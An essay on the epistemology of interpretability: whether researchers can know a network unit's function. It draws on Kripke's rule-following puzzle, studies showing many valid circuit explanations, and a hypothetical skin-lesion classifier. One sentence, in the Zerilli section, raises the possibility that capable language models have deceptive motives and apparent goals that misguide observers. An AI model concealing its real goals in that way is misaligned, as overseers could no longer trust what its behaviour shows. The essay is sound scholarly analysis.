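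They illustrate this with networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right on the image, because the positive and negative images came from different sources. Their performance fell by about half at new hospitals. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied on the markers, but could not show that the markers had nothing to do with the disease.

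Oh and Jin don't dispute that those networks relied on markers. They accept that reliability can justify belief in a prediction, and they count an account of a network's circuits as a description of the network. In the lesion case, they would not object to the claim that the classifier relies on rulers, only to inferring from it that rulers have something to do with cancer. Their conclusion therefore doesn't count against a reliabilist account of explanations of the model.

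One of their supporting arguments does carry over by analogy. They imagine two models that match a phenomenon perfectly on every input, only one of which shares its internal structure. A scientist who uses that one and infers the phenomenon's structure from a faithful explanation of the model ends up with a true belief, but only by luck, because the other model would have been just as reliable and her explanation of it just as faithful. Similarly, a researcher whose account of U predicts every activation would have an equally perfect record if a rival account of U's function were the right one.

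Oh and Jin conclude that credentials cannot justify a true belief if a false one would satisfy them equally well. This standard is too strict if taken literally, because a driver would have no justification for believing that her car is where she parked it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly anyone would know anything about the world if evidence had to exclude every possibility of error. A fallible belief can be justified when error is unlikely. For U, the likelihood of error depends on how often units with its profile have each function, which the users of the labelling program did not know.

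### Testing a method without an answer key

Comparing the program's labels with the correct ones would give that figure directly, but nobody has a list of correct functions for trained units. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that people can almost always explain a single model decision in many ways. The approaches they call pragmatist or reliabilist justify an explanation by how well it does on tasks outside the explanation itself.

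Prediction is one such task. A researcher can test whether the label "ruler detector" lets her predict how a unit responds to new images and what happens when she removes the unit. This would expose many of Maya's possible mistakes. For example, a photograph with a ruler and no pen marks would leave the 36 pen-mark units inactive. But the researcher cannot use this test to tell whether U is a ruler detector or a malignancy indicator if both accounts predict the same activations.

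In another of Oh and Jin's cases, a network might be responding to how patients lie for an X-ray instead of to their illness. If illness and position go together in every available patient, testing the network on more of them will not reveal which one it uses. Researchers could settle the matter by X-raying one sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones. The corresponding images for U, the 450 photographs of benign lesions with rulers, already exist but have not settled the dispute.

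Researchers could also test a labelling program on networks that engineers had built by hand, where the builders' intentions would supply the correct answers. Good results would be some evidence that the program works, but trained networks may differ from hand-built ones in important ways. For example, many of their units respond to several unrelated things. Labelling units from the finished network alone also faces a problem in principle. Suppose one engineer builds a unit to detect rulers. Another, who knows that clinicians measure worrying lesions with rulers, builds an identical unit as a simple indicator of malignancy. A program that inspects only the finished networks must give both units the same label, so if each has a single function, it is wrong about at least one. Nobody knows how often trained networks contain units that look the same but have different functions.

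A reliabilist can answer that a method can give people knowledge even if nobody has measured its reliability. Philosophers widely agree that a person can know something without knowing that she meets the conditions for knowledge. If the labelling program is reliable enough and luck plays no part, its users know what U is for, even if they cannot prove it to a sceptic. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats premise 5 as obvious. It is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether to accept an explanation, because she needs some reason to think the method is reliable.

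A long record without known errors would not give her much of a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Mylan Engel's point that the victims of many Gettier cases would never find out they were in one, so their past experience does not show that such cases are rare. Mistakes about functions could be equally hard to detect. A researcher with the wrong account of U would keep making correct predictions about it for as long as she studied it.

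### Settling for understanding

Perhaps people who ask for explanations of AI want to understand a model, and understanding does not require knowledge of functions. Páez distinguishes understanding why from knowing why in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Someone who has heard from reliable sources that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth knows why it is warming. He may still have no idea what would happen if human activity stopped or a huge volcano erupted, in which case he understands very little.

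Although understanding demands more than knowledge in this respect, Páez argues that it demands less in another, because an explanation can give understanding without being true. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard had argued that a false explanation can't give understanding. If faulty wiring burned down a house and the owner blames vandals, she plainly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. The theory is strictly false, but it would be strange to say that this alone prevents him from understanding the collapse. Páez likewise recommends that people approach opaque networks with simplified models that are accurate enough for their users' purposes.

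Páez makes a weaker case for giving up on truth than for simplification. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he argues that nobody can verify a true explanation of a network's output, partly because many different settings of the weights give equivalent models and nobody can tell which of them produced the output. That would be a problem for someone who had to infer the weights from the training data, but an engineer with access to the model can read them and give a true, if very long, account of how the activations led to the output. Outsiders may be unable to do this if a company keeps its model secret, but that is a separate obstacle from the one Páez describes.

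It's also doubtful that this tolerance of falsehood extends to functions. Páez mentions subway maps, which distort distances but are useless unless they have the right lines, stations and intersections. The function in a functionalist explanation is more like a station than a distance. Newton's physics gives nearly the right forces on a bridge, but if U's job is to indicate malignancy, "U's job is to detect rulers" is not nearly right, because it makes a false alarm count as a success. Someone who accepts the ruler description as good enough concedes that he doesn't know U's function and has decided that he doesn't need to for his purposes.

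Páez also criticises functional understanding, but he uses the term differently. A mechanistic explanation of why an alarm clock beeps is that a circuit has closed, and a functional one is that its owner set it for that time. In his sense, functional understanding of a network means knowing its overall purpose and how its inputs relate to its outputs. He thinks people who settle for this treat the model as an oracle. In his view, they can't tell whether patterns in past data will continue to hold, are prone to accept explanations that confirm their expectations, and can't assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

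These criticisms apply to explanations that don't describe the model's internals. A clinic that never puts rulers in its photographs would learn little from being told that the lesion classifier is for finding melanomas. It would learn something important from an explanation that mentions U, because the classifier would lose one of its main cues there. But the clinic would need to know only what U responds to and how it changes the score, not whether that is U's function.

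Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends more carefully the use of explanations that are not entirely true. He discusses LIME, which alters an input many times and fits a surrogate, here a simple linear model, to the network's outputs. Critics object that the surrogate works nothing like the network and sometimes disagrees with it, so it provides only a rationalisation. Fleisher compares it to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature as if the molecules did not interact. Ignoring their interactions makes the law simpler, signals that the interactions hardly matter in ordinary conditions, and directs attention to a real causal pattern. LIME can do the same, and in one well-known case it revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

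Calling a unit a ruler detector may be an idealisation in this sense if the unit also responds weakly to other things. But physicists know that molecules interact, and they know roughly when this matters. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) requires such awareness, arguing that simplified explanations keep their value as long as people recognise where they depart from the truth. On this view, an engineer may knowingly ignore a unit's weak responses. The explanation of U's function does not meet this condition, because nobody knows whether "ruler detector" departs from the truth at all.

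Fleisher gives up accuracy in detail, but he still requires an explanation to convey real information about causes, and he doesn't extend his tolerance to every setting. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, her income must have driven the decision, because she is owed the true reason. Some researchers would also reject this concession on principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as a search for explanations that cite real entities, rather than ones that merely help people predict or make sense of a model. On that definition, treating functions as convenient fictions means abandoning mechanistic interpretability.

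### Beliefs and goals instead of parts

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli doesn't explain decisions by the system's parts at all, at least when the aim is to judge whether a decision was justified. He draws on Daniel Dennett's account of three ways to predict what a thing will do: using physics, considering what its parts are designed to do, or treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The third way, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is usually the most practical with a chess computer. A player who assumes it knows the rules and wants to win can predict its moves fairly well without knowing anything about its circuits.

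People already judge one another's decisions in this way. They don't ask for brain scans of council members to judge a ban on tall buildings. Zerilli argues that machines that take over human decisions should generally be held to the same standard. A brief explanation that allows accurate predictions is then often good enough. For example, saying that the wolf classifier "believed" that snow indicates a wolf explains its answer, helps predict others, and immediately shows that the answer was unjustified. Zerilli doesn't claim that the network literally has beliefs, only that it is useful to talk this way.

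The same approach works well for the benign lesion. From the explanation "The classifier takes a ruler as a sign of malignancy, and there was a ruler in the photograph," a dermatologist can see why she should disregard the result. The explanation does not mention U, so premise 1 doesn't apply to it. There are still rival explanations, such as that the classifier takes signs of a clinician's concern as evidence of malignancy. But neither a ruler nor a clinician's concern is a feature of the lesion, so the dermatologist would reach the same verdict on either account, even if the Epistemic Argument is sound.

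An explanation that accurately predicts a model's outputs will not always be enough. Zerilli discusses a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately, and he thinks that would make it valuable, but he admits it would be somewhat misleading. A court deciding whether the model used race directly would need to know more. Zerilli also assumes that machine learning systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for a lesion classifier but out of date for the most capable language models, whose apparent goals may be a poor guide to what they will do.

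Zerilli concedes that people who want to repair or control a system need explanations at the level of its design, which is where functionalist explanations belong. Yet even an engineer who wants to stop the lesion classifier from reacting to rulers may not need to know what U is for. Once she knows what makes U fire and how it affects the score, she can reduce the weight between them and check the results. She has to decide what U is for only if she wants to say that U itself malfunctioned, and that the fault was not in how the rest of the network used it.

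## Whether structure and behaviour single out one function

To say whether U malfunctioned on the benign lesion, we must first say what U is for. According to Premise 4, the network's present structure and behaviour cannot settle this, because they fit several incompatible functions equally well. Saul Kripke argued for a similar conclusion about machines in general, and since 2025 several research groups have run experiments that bear on whether it holds for neural networks.

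### Plus, quus and a machine from nowhere

Kripke's puzzle involves a deviant rule he calls "quus". *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) discusses a version that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has therefore followed both rules. Both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. For 68 and 57, however, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

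Suppose now that a walker finds a calculating machine in a field, with no manual and no maker's name. She tries it on numbers below 57, and every answer fits both rules. The obvious next step is to enter 68 and 57. But machines sometimes go wrong, so she can describe either result in two ways:

| Output for 68 and 57 | If the machine is for adding | If the machine is for quus |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | correct | malfunction |
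| 5 | malfunction | correct |

More tests will not remove the difficulty, because each new answer fits the same two descriptions. A rival rule can also set its threshold above the largest number anyone has tried.

In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) explains a 1984 lecture in which Kripke applied this reasoning to machines and brains. The rival rule there is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers when both are below some enormous number N, and zero otherwise. If N has more digits than any machine could store, no machine will ever receive a number that large, so a multiplying machine and a nultiplying one need never differ in what they actually do.

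A real machine has limited storage. Given a number above N, it would run out of room or wear out before it produced either the product or zero. Its actual dispositions therefore fit neither rule perfectly, so we can't use what it would do with a number that large to determine which rule it follows.

### Why breakdown matters

Someone who thinks the machine multiplies can reply that it would always give the product if nothing went wrong. Kripke's answer, which Burgess regards as the most important point in the lecture, is that a machine goes wrong when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and no list of its physical properties includes what it is supposed to do. The physical facts may well establish that it is malfunctioning if considered as a multiplier and working properly if considered as a nultiplier, but they do not establish which of the two we ought to consider it to be.

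Ordinary computers provide a less exotic example. Many small processors store a number in eight bits, which can hold any whole number from 0 to 255. If such a processor adds 200 and 100 and keeps only the eight bits that fit, it outputs 44, which is 300 − 256. A programmer who wanted the sum calls this an overflow error, but one who wanted numbers that start again from 0 after 255 calls the same output from the same circuit the right answer.

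Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, presents the problem as circular. People have to idealise to find out which function a machine computes, setting aside its breakdowns, but they can't tell which events are breakdowns unless they already know which function it computes. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), Buechner extends the argument to physical computers and denies that it is only a weak scepticism, by which he means one that leaves some source of evidence open.

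People rarely notice the circle because most machines come with evidence from outside the mechanism. Somebody designed the calculator to multiply, and its users can find out what the designer intended. Burgess reports that Kripke thought the problem arises for a machine that fell from the sky, and for a brain, since no designer has told anyone what brains are for. Burgess adds that evolution does not help, because natural selection explains what hearts do without making it their purpose. Externalists about function reject that last claim. The rest of the argument fits the Epistemic Argument closely, since in both, makers' intentions can fix a function but present physical facts cannot do so without them.

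### Stabler's reply, and networks without a specification

In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), Edward Stabler argues that a small, natural addition to the usual account of physical computation is enough to answer Kripke without making the account circular.

Any further condition meant to single out one function has to identify normal operation without mentioning that function. For the machine in the field, we could find out how each gear moves the next, then work out what the machine would output if every gear kept moving its neighbour in that way and further gears were available whenever a number needed them. If the machine carries digits as an ordinary adding machine does, it would output the sum, because it lacks the part that a quus machine would need to compare numbers with 57. A sceptic can still insist that this is a quus machine that left the factory without that part,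 but this hypothesis is about something that is not in the machine, and only the history of the factory could support it.

This type of reply seems strong for calculators, and it also works for a trained network treated as arithmetic. An image classifier accepts a fixed number of pixels, each with a finite number of brightness values, so its possible inputs are finite. Its weights determine the score for each one, including photographs that nobody will ever take. Engineers also wrote the code that multiplies and adds, so if a chip multiplied wrongly, they could explain why that was a malfunction. But when the lesion classifier classified a benign lesion as malignant, every multiplication was correct, so there was no malfunction of this kind.

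The dispute about U concerns a level above this one, which the engineers' specification doesn't cover. To apply Stabler's strategy there, we would have to describe the conditions in which U operates normally. If U's function is to detect rulers, a sharp photograph is enough. If its function is to indicate malignancy, conditions are normal when clinicians measure malignant lesions but not harmless ones, and the 450 photographs of benign lesions with rulers are abnormal. Choosing between these two sets of conditions requires already knowing U's function, so the circularity Buechner describes arises again.

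Burgess begins his paper by distinguishing activity from purpose, which explains why the reply works in one case and not the other. He quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines a function as an activity or purpose natural to or intended for a thing, and he warns against sliding from activity to purpose. Stabler's strategy can plausibly identify which activity a machine is performing. That is enough for the walker if she only wants to predict the next answer, but a person who blames U for a mistake is talking about U's purpose.

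### Language models that add until the numbers get long

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's challenge to language models. A model learns from a finite set of examples, and researchers then test it on others, some outside the range it trained on. Barman and colleagues argue that success on such tests doesn't show the model has acquired the rule, because the new examples are only another finite set.

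Barman and colleagues illustrate the worry with experiments on addition. All the models they tested were close to perfect on numbers no longer than those in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The researchers tried six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of correct answers, some considerably, but none removed the sudden drop. They take the drop as a sign that the models had learned regularities tied to the training range, since a system that had learned the rule for addition should stay accurate on longer numbers, or at worst get gradually less accurate.

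The inference is reasonable but not secure, because it relies on an assumption about how adders fail. The eight-bit processor adds perfectly up to 255 and then fails abruptly because it runs out of storage. A language model might similarly carry digits correctly and fail only because it loses track of which column it is in. It would then be an adder with a narrow range, and the same wrong answers would count as breakdowns. Examining the model's present structure might show whether it works this way or has memorised a separate set of patterns for each length of number, which its behaviour alone leaves unclear.

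Barman and colleagues also discuss Kripke's own solution to the puzzle about rules. In that solution, 125 is the correct answer because it survives a community's practice of correcting its members, not because of some fact inside the speaker. They add that this practice determines which answers are correct but does not identify the ability that produces them. Anyone who extends the solution to networks accepts that something outside the network determines what counts as a mistake.

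### Every explanation of a very small network

Quus and nultiplication are contrived. If every rival to a functionalist explanation were like them, premise 4 would be hard to take seriously, because simplicity counts when we judge whether evidence fits two hypotheses equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for more ordinary rivals, using networks so small that they could search through the possible explanations systematically.

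Each network had two inputs, two small hidden layers of equal size, and one output for each task. Each task was to compute a logic gate, which turns two yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. One of the gates, XOR, outputs yes when exactly one input is yes. The researchers trained each network until its mean squared error fell below 0.001 per gate, then searched for explanations in two ways.

One search began with circuits, the parts of a network that remain when some units and connections are removed. The researchers ran each circuit by itself and kept it if it gave the right output in every case. In their first example, they tested every possible circuit. They then looked for a consistent reading of the units in each surviving circuit. In such a reading, each unit has a cut-off that separates activations counted as "yes" from those counted as "no", and the unit behaves like a logic gate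 acting on the units before it.

The other search began with algorithms. A formula for XOR such as "at least one is on, and not both" has intermediate steps, and the researchers looked for units that encode the results of those steps. They tested each proposed match by interchange, copying a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. A match passed only if, in every case, the network's output changed exactly as the formula predicted.

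In one XOR network with three units per hidden layer, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all. In the other search, the researchers tried only two formulas and found 159 ways of matching them to the network, with perfect matches for both.

As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. Training on noisy inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that passed.

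Some of these counts are lower bounds. In the larger comparison, for example, the researchers examined only circuits that left out at least about 30% of the network. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### What the rivals disagree about

The totals are less alarming when one looks at what the explanations actually claim. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings. Half of them treat a certain unit in the first hidden layer as computing "not both inputs are on", with a cut-off of −0.003. The other half treat it as computing "neither input is on", with a cut-off of 0.321. These figures allow only one ordering of the unit's activations:

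| Inputs | Activation | "Not both" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | above 0.321 | yes | yes |
| One on | between −0.003 and 0.321 | yes | no |
| Both on | below −0.003 | no | no |

The unit's activation falls as more inputs come on, and each reading places the cutoff at a different activation level. This is a small version of Kripke's problem. If some disturbance lowered the activation for "both off" to 0.2, the unit would fail on the "neither" reading but succeed on the "not both" reading.

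An interchange test can decide between these readings. Suppose a researcher runs the network with both inputs off and copies in the unit's activation from a run with one input on. If the unit signals only "not both", this should make no difference, because "not both" is true in both runs. If it signals "neither", the signal changes and the output may change too. Méloux and colleagues applied such tests to this network with 56 formulas for XOR, and only four passed. In every match they list for those four, this unit carries whether at least one input is on, and never whether both are. The comparison is not exact, because the interchange tests used the whole network and the 24 readings concern a stripped-down circuit, but the better experiment still seems to have resolved a real disagreement.

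The four surviving formulas differ very little. One is "at least one, and not both". Another is "not (both or neither)", which is equivalent but swaps "yes" and "no" at the intermediate steps. The other two repeat a clause. The matches also differ in which of two units carries "at least one", apparently because both do. Across the networks of this size in the standard set-up, an average of 2.7 formulas passed the interchange tests, compared with 107,000 circuit readings, so the enormous totals come mostly from the weaker test.

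The problem remains, because the number of matches also grew quickly with network size, and nobody has checked which of the thousands in the larger networks are real disagreements and which are rewordings. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they share a goal and a method of simplification but propose either different algorithms or different locations for the same algorithm. This standard is too loose for premise 4, which requires explanations that cannot both be true. A useful test is whether some possible activation would count as success on one account of a component's function and as failure on the other. "Neither" and "not both" conflict by this test, but "both" and "not both" do not if low activations count as "yes" for the first and high activations count as "yes" for the second.

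Descriptions at different levels usually don't conflict either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. "The classifier estimates the risk of cancer", "it treats rulers as evidence" and "it multiplies these numbers by those weights" can all be true of the same event.

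Much of the recent evidence that circuits are not unique concerns differences of this harmless type. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each got every case right alone but shared only 96 connections. When they repeated the search 20 times, penalising overlap with the circuits already found, the 20 circuits had 11 connections in common out of 7,382. This is strong evidence against calling any one of them *the* mechanism for the task, but it is consistent with saying that each of the first two circuits can do the task.

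*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits with different structures do different things. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks to use two different rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components, and found that their method detected the difference. This makes it more credible that the 75 circuits do the same thing.

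A third hypothesis gives U both functions at different levels, so that U detects rulers in order to indicate malignancy, as the heart pumps in order to circulate blood. U could then succeed at its immediate task on the benign lesion and fail at its further one, just as a heart can pump well while a burst artery stops the blood from circulating. But this hypothesis conflicts with the claim that U has only one of the functions, so it does not show that the original accounts differ only in level. It also assumes that indicating malignancy is a purpose of U and not merely an effect, which was the point in dispute.

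### Random networks and known answers

Researchers can also check a method of interpretation by testing it on cases where they already know what it should find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar results from AI, where methods produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing.

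To test whether a network runs a certain algorithm, researchers translate its activations into the algorithm's variables. They then swap the values of these variables between runs on different inputs and count how often the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm matches any network that solves the task. The proof relies on some fairly mild assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input.

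Their experiments went further than the proof, since they included networks that could not do the task. With a complicated translation, an algorithm for choosing between two names scored 100% on language models with random weights. One model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the match was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. With a linear translation, which only rotates or reflects the space of activations, the match came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

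Burgess mentions that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on which program one has in mind and on how one construes the machine as running it. The translations in these experiments are such construals. If every construal is admissible, present structure and behaviour fit almost any algorithm, and premise 4 is true for an uninteresting reason, because the translation itself performs the computation it attributes to the network. If only linear translations are admissible, the evidence rules out some algorithms. This restriction needs defending, since nobody has shown that networks always store information linearly.

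In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations that they had generated from 3,200 known features. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a long list of features and rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few of them. When some features occurred far more often than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

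On a real language model, where nobody knows the true features, ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 on a standard measure of how interpretable their features were, and versions with some parts fixed or nearly fixed at random values scored 0.87. In tests of editing the model's knowledge, the ordinary ones scored 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.73. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which features from random language models got scores surprisingly close to those from trained ones.

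These results are strong evidence against trusting an explanation just because it scores well on the usual measures. They give weaker support to premise 4, which concerns everything that present structure and behaviour could reveal, not only what current scores do. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how much can depend on the choice of experiment. He found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when he replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed. Their activations were nearly constant, so they were supplying something the model needed for all these questions rather than information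 about a particular city. The zeroing experiment was consistent with both hypotheses, but the swap was strong evidence against the hypothesis that the neurons carried information about particular cities.

### Simplicity and faithfulness as tie-breakers

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, and they commonly prefer the simpler one, or the one that explains more with less. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want interpretability researchers to do the same. They think a good explanation compresses what it explains by exploiting regularities. They also want explanations to have "explanatory faithfulness", which an explanation has to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. This is stricter than "behavioural faithfulness", which requires only that an explanation yield the same outputs as the model.

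This second requirement separates the two college admissions systems, which make the same decisions but differ inside. It also rules out most explanations that merely rationalise a model's answers, and it would count against a quus hypothesis about a network that contained nothing corresponding to the threshold.

Even so, these virtues do not always narrow the candidates to one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one remained even when they preferred the sparsest circuits, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that two minimal explanations can be mirror images of each other. For example, if two units in an XOR network had the same connections, an explanation that cites one would be just as simple as an explanation that cites the other. Such ties are mostly harmless, because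 the explanations assign the same role to interchangeable units.

It is harder to say why the simpler of two explanations should be more likely to be true. Kripke considered the suggestion that people mean multiplication because it is the simplest function that fits their answers. According to Burgess, Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about it. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis reply that some distinctions are natural whatever people think of them, and that a person's imperfect usage picks out the nearest natural one. Burgess finds this hard to believe. Even if it were true, it would help little with networks without some way to tell which functions are natural.

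Simplicity would be a guide to the truth about trained networks if training tended to produce simple mechanisms and researchers measured simplicity in a way that matched that tendency. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, a preference for sparse explanations worked to the extent that it fitted the process that had produced the activations. In an easier version of the test, where every feature was equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features and another recovered 3 out of 3,200. The successful type had to use a fixed number of features for every example, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to this stricter limit. The limit suited the data because the researchers had combined about 20 features in each example. The same autoencoder recovered only 43% of the features when they varied in frequency.

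Evidence that a preference, such as one for simplicity, fits the training process must come partly from studying training, for instance by checking which mechanisms networks develop under known conditions. This weakens the claim, made in defence of the Epistemic Argument, that a log of the training run adds nothing for anyone who already has the weights. Even if present facts fix a component's function, researchers could use knowledge of how training works to choose between several readings of those facts. Researchers who justify a preference for simplicity this way rely on evidence from outside the network, but they need not accept that anything outside it determines the function.

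Compression strongly favours rulers as an account of what U responds to. "It fires when there is a ruler" describes U's activity on all 10,000 images, whereas "It fires when the lesion is malignant" has 550 exceptions, which would take about 3,000 bits to specify. Faithfulness does not decide between the disputed accounts of U's function, because someone who thinks U is a poor indicator of malignancy accepts the same activations at every layer and agrees that U fires for rulers. The two sides would need a further principle to get from the best summary of what a component does to what it is for. That principle probably should not be that a component is for detecting whatever it responds to, since the best summary of what a kitchen smoke alarm responds to would have to mention toast, which the alarm is not there to detect.

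## Whether a component's present causal role is enough

A defender of functionalist explanation could drop the question of what a component is supposed to do and hold that its function is just its present causal role. Researchers can discover that role by experiment, without asking how the network came about or what anyone wants from it.

### Functions without purposes

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave the best-known version of this view. Earlier philosophers had mostly assumed that stating a thing's function explains why the thing is there. Cummins accepts this for a sundial's pointer, which somebody put there to cast a useful shadow. But nobody put hearts into animals, and he argues that the heart's pumping explains how the body circulates blood rather than why the heart is there.

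His definition, slightly simplified, is that a component x has the function of doing φ in a system S, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to do ψ, if and only if

- x is capable of doing φ in S, and
- A adequately explains S's capacity to do ψ partly by citing x's capacity to do φ.

An assembly line can build a product because each worker or machine can perform a simpler task and the tasks happen in the right order. A worker does many things during a shift, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products, he may have a different function for each.

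Cummins deliberately leaves out the intentions of designers and users. Some things that scientists analyse, he says, have no designer or regular use. In other cases, such as brains and devices dug up by archaeologists, nobody knows the designer or the use. What a thing does may also differ from what people intended, and in 1975 he gave complex computers as one example.

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, thinks Cummins says too little about how parts must be organised. For Craver, a part has a role within a mechanism, whose parts act on one another in a particular arrangement and order. A glass of gin is not organised this way, since stirring it does not change its volume, but a body would not survive if its heart and a kidney changed places.

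Craver also points out that the heart's role can be correctly described in several ways: it contracts, expels blood, pumps blood around the body, and distributes oxygen. Each description takes in more of the heart's surroundings than the one before. Similarly, U produces a 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough, fires for rulers, raises the malignancy score, and helps the classifier find cancers. These descriptions are compatible, so we no longer have to choose between "ruler detector" and "malignancy indicator".

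The last description is true only where clinicians tend to put rulers beside cancers. In a clinic that never uses rulers, U would not help find anything. Cummins gives a similar example from biology. Some single-celled organisms have a small sac that expels excess water, which keeps them from bursting in fresh water. Related species in the sea have the same sac but no excess water to expel, so it doesn't have that function there. A present causal role can therefore depend on a system's surroundings, though not on its history.

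### An experiment on U

Suppose the classifier answers "malignant" when its score is above zero, and the benign lesion with a ruler beside it scores +1.5. A researcher digitally erases the ruler, and the score falls to −3.0. She also erases a patch of bare skin of the same size to check that retouching alone does not have this effect. Then she pastes a ruler into other photographs to check that the effect is not limited to this one. Winkler and colleagues ran this last kind of test with digitally added scale bars.

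These steps show that rulers matter to the classifier, but not that U has anything to do with it. To find that out, the researcher fixes U's activation at 0 or 1 and runs both versions of the photograph again. The scores are invented:

| | U responds normally | U held at 0 | U held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler present | +1.5 | −2.6 | +1.5 |
| Ruler erased | −3.0 | −3.0 | +1.1 |

The ruler normally adds 4.5 points to the score, but it adds only 0.4 when U is held at 0. U therefore accounts for 4.1 points of the effect, and the other 0.4 don't depend on it. Holding U at 0 makes no difference when the ruler is absent, so U does not simply raise every score. Holding U at 1 produces the answer "malignant" when there is no ruler in the picture.

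If switching U off had changed nothing, the researcher could not have concluded that U has no role. Cummins notes that a person can ordinarily do without the left kidney, because the right one can remove the waste alone, yet removing waste is still a function of the left kidney. A network may likewise contain a second ruler unit that can do the same work without U, and the researcher would then have to switch off both to see an effect.

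The pasted rulers also help to show whether U responds to rulers or to a clinician's concern. In the original photographs, a ruler always indicates that a clinician was worried. The researcher pasted rulers beside lesions that had not worried any clinician, so if U still fires, it responds to the ruler itself. Someone could still argue that U's purpose is to signal a clinician's concern and that it misfires on the pasted rulers, but this is no longer a claim about its causal role.

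### From one unit to a whole network

Researchers might find such roles throughout a network by using strategies from biology, as Kästner and Crook recommend in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They would break a capacity into simpler ones, look for the parts responsible for each, and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned.

The main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1. They generated images that activated particular neurons as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families, and found some that seemed to detect curves. These neurons also responded to curves in ordinary photographs. The neurons might have been responding only to certain curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that changing the curves' colour and fill made no difference.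 They then traced the connections back from these neurons. Units that respond to simple stripes feed units that respond to lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe how it works.

Finally, one of the researchers built a circuit with the same structure, setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. Similar responses alone would be weaker evidence than a severe test provides, since different circuits can respond alike. But the researchers had also read the pattern of connections off the original weights, and the two kinds of evidence together are convincing.

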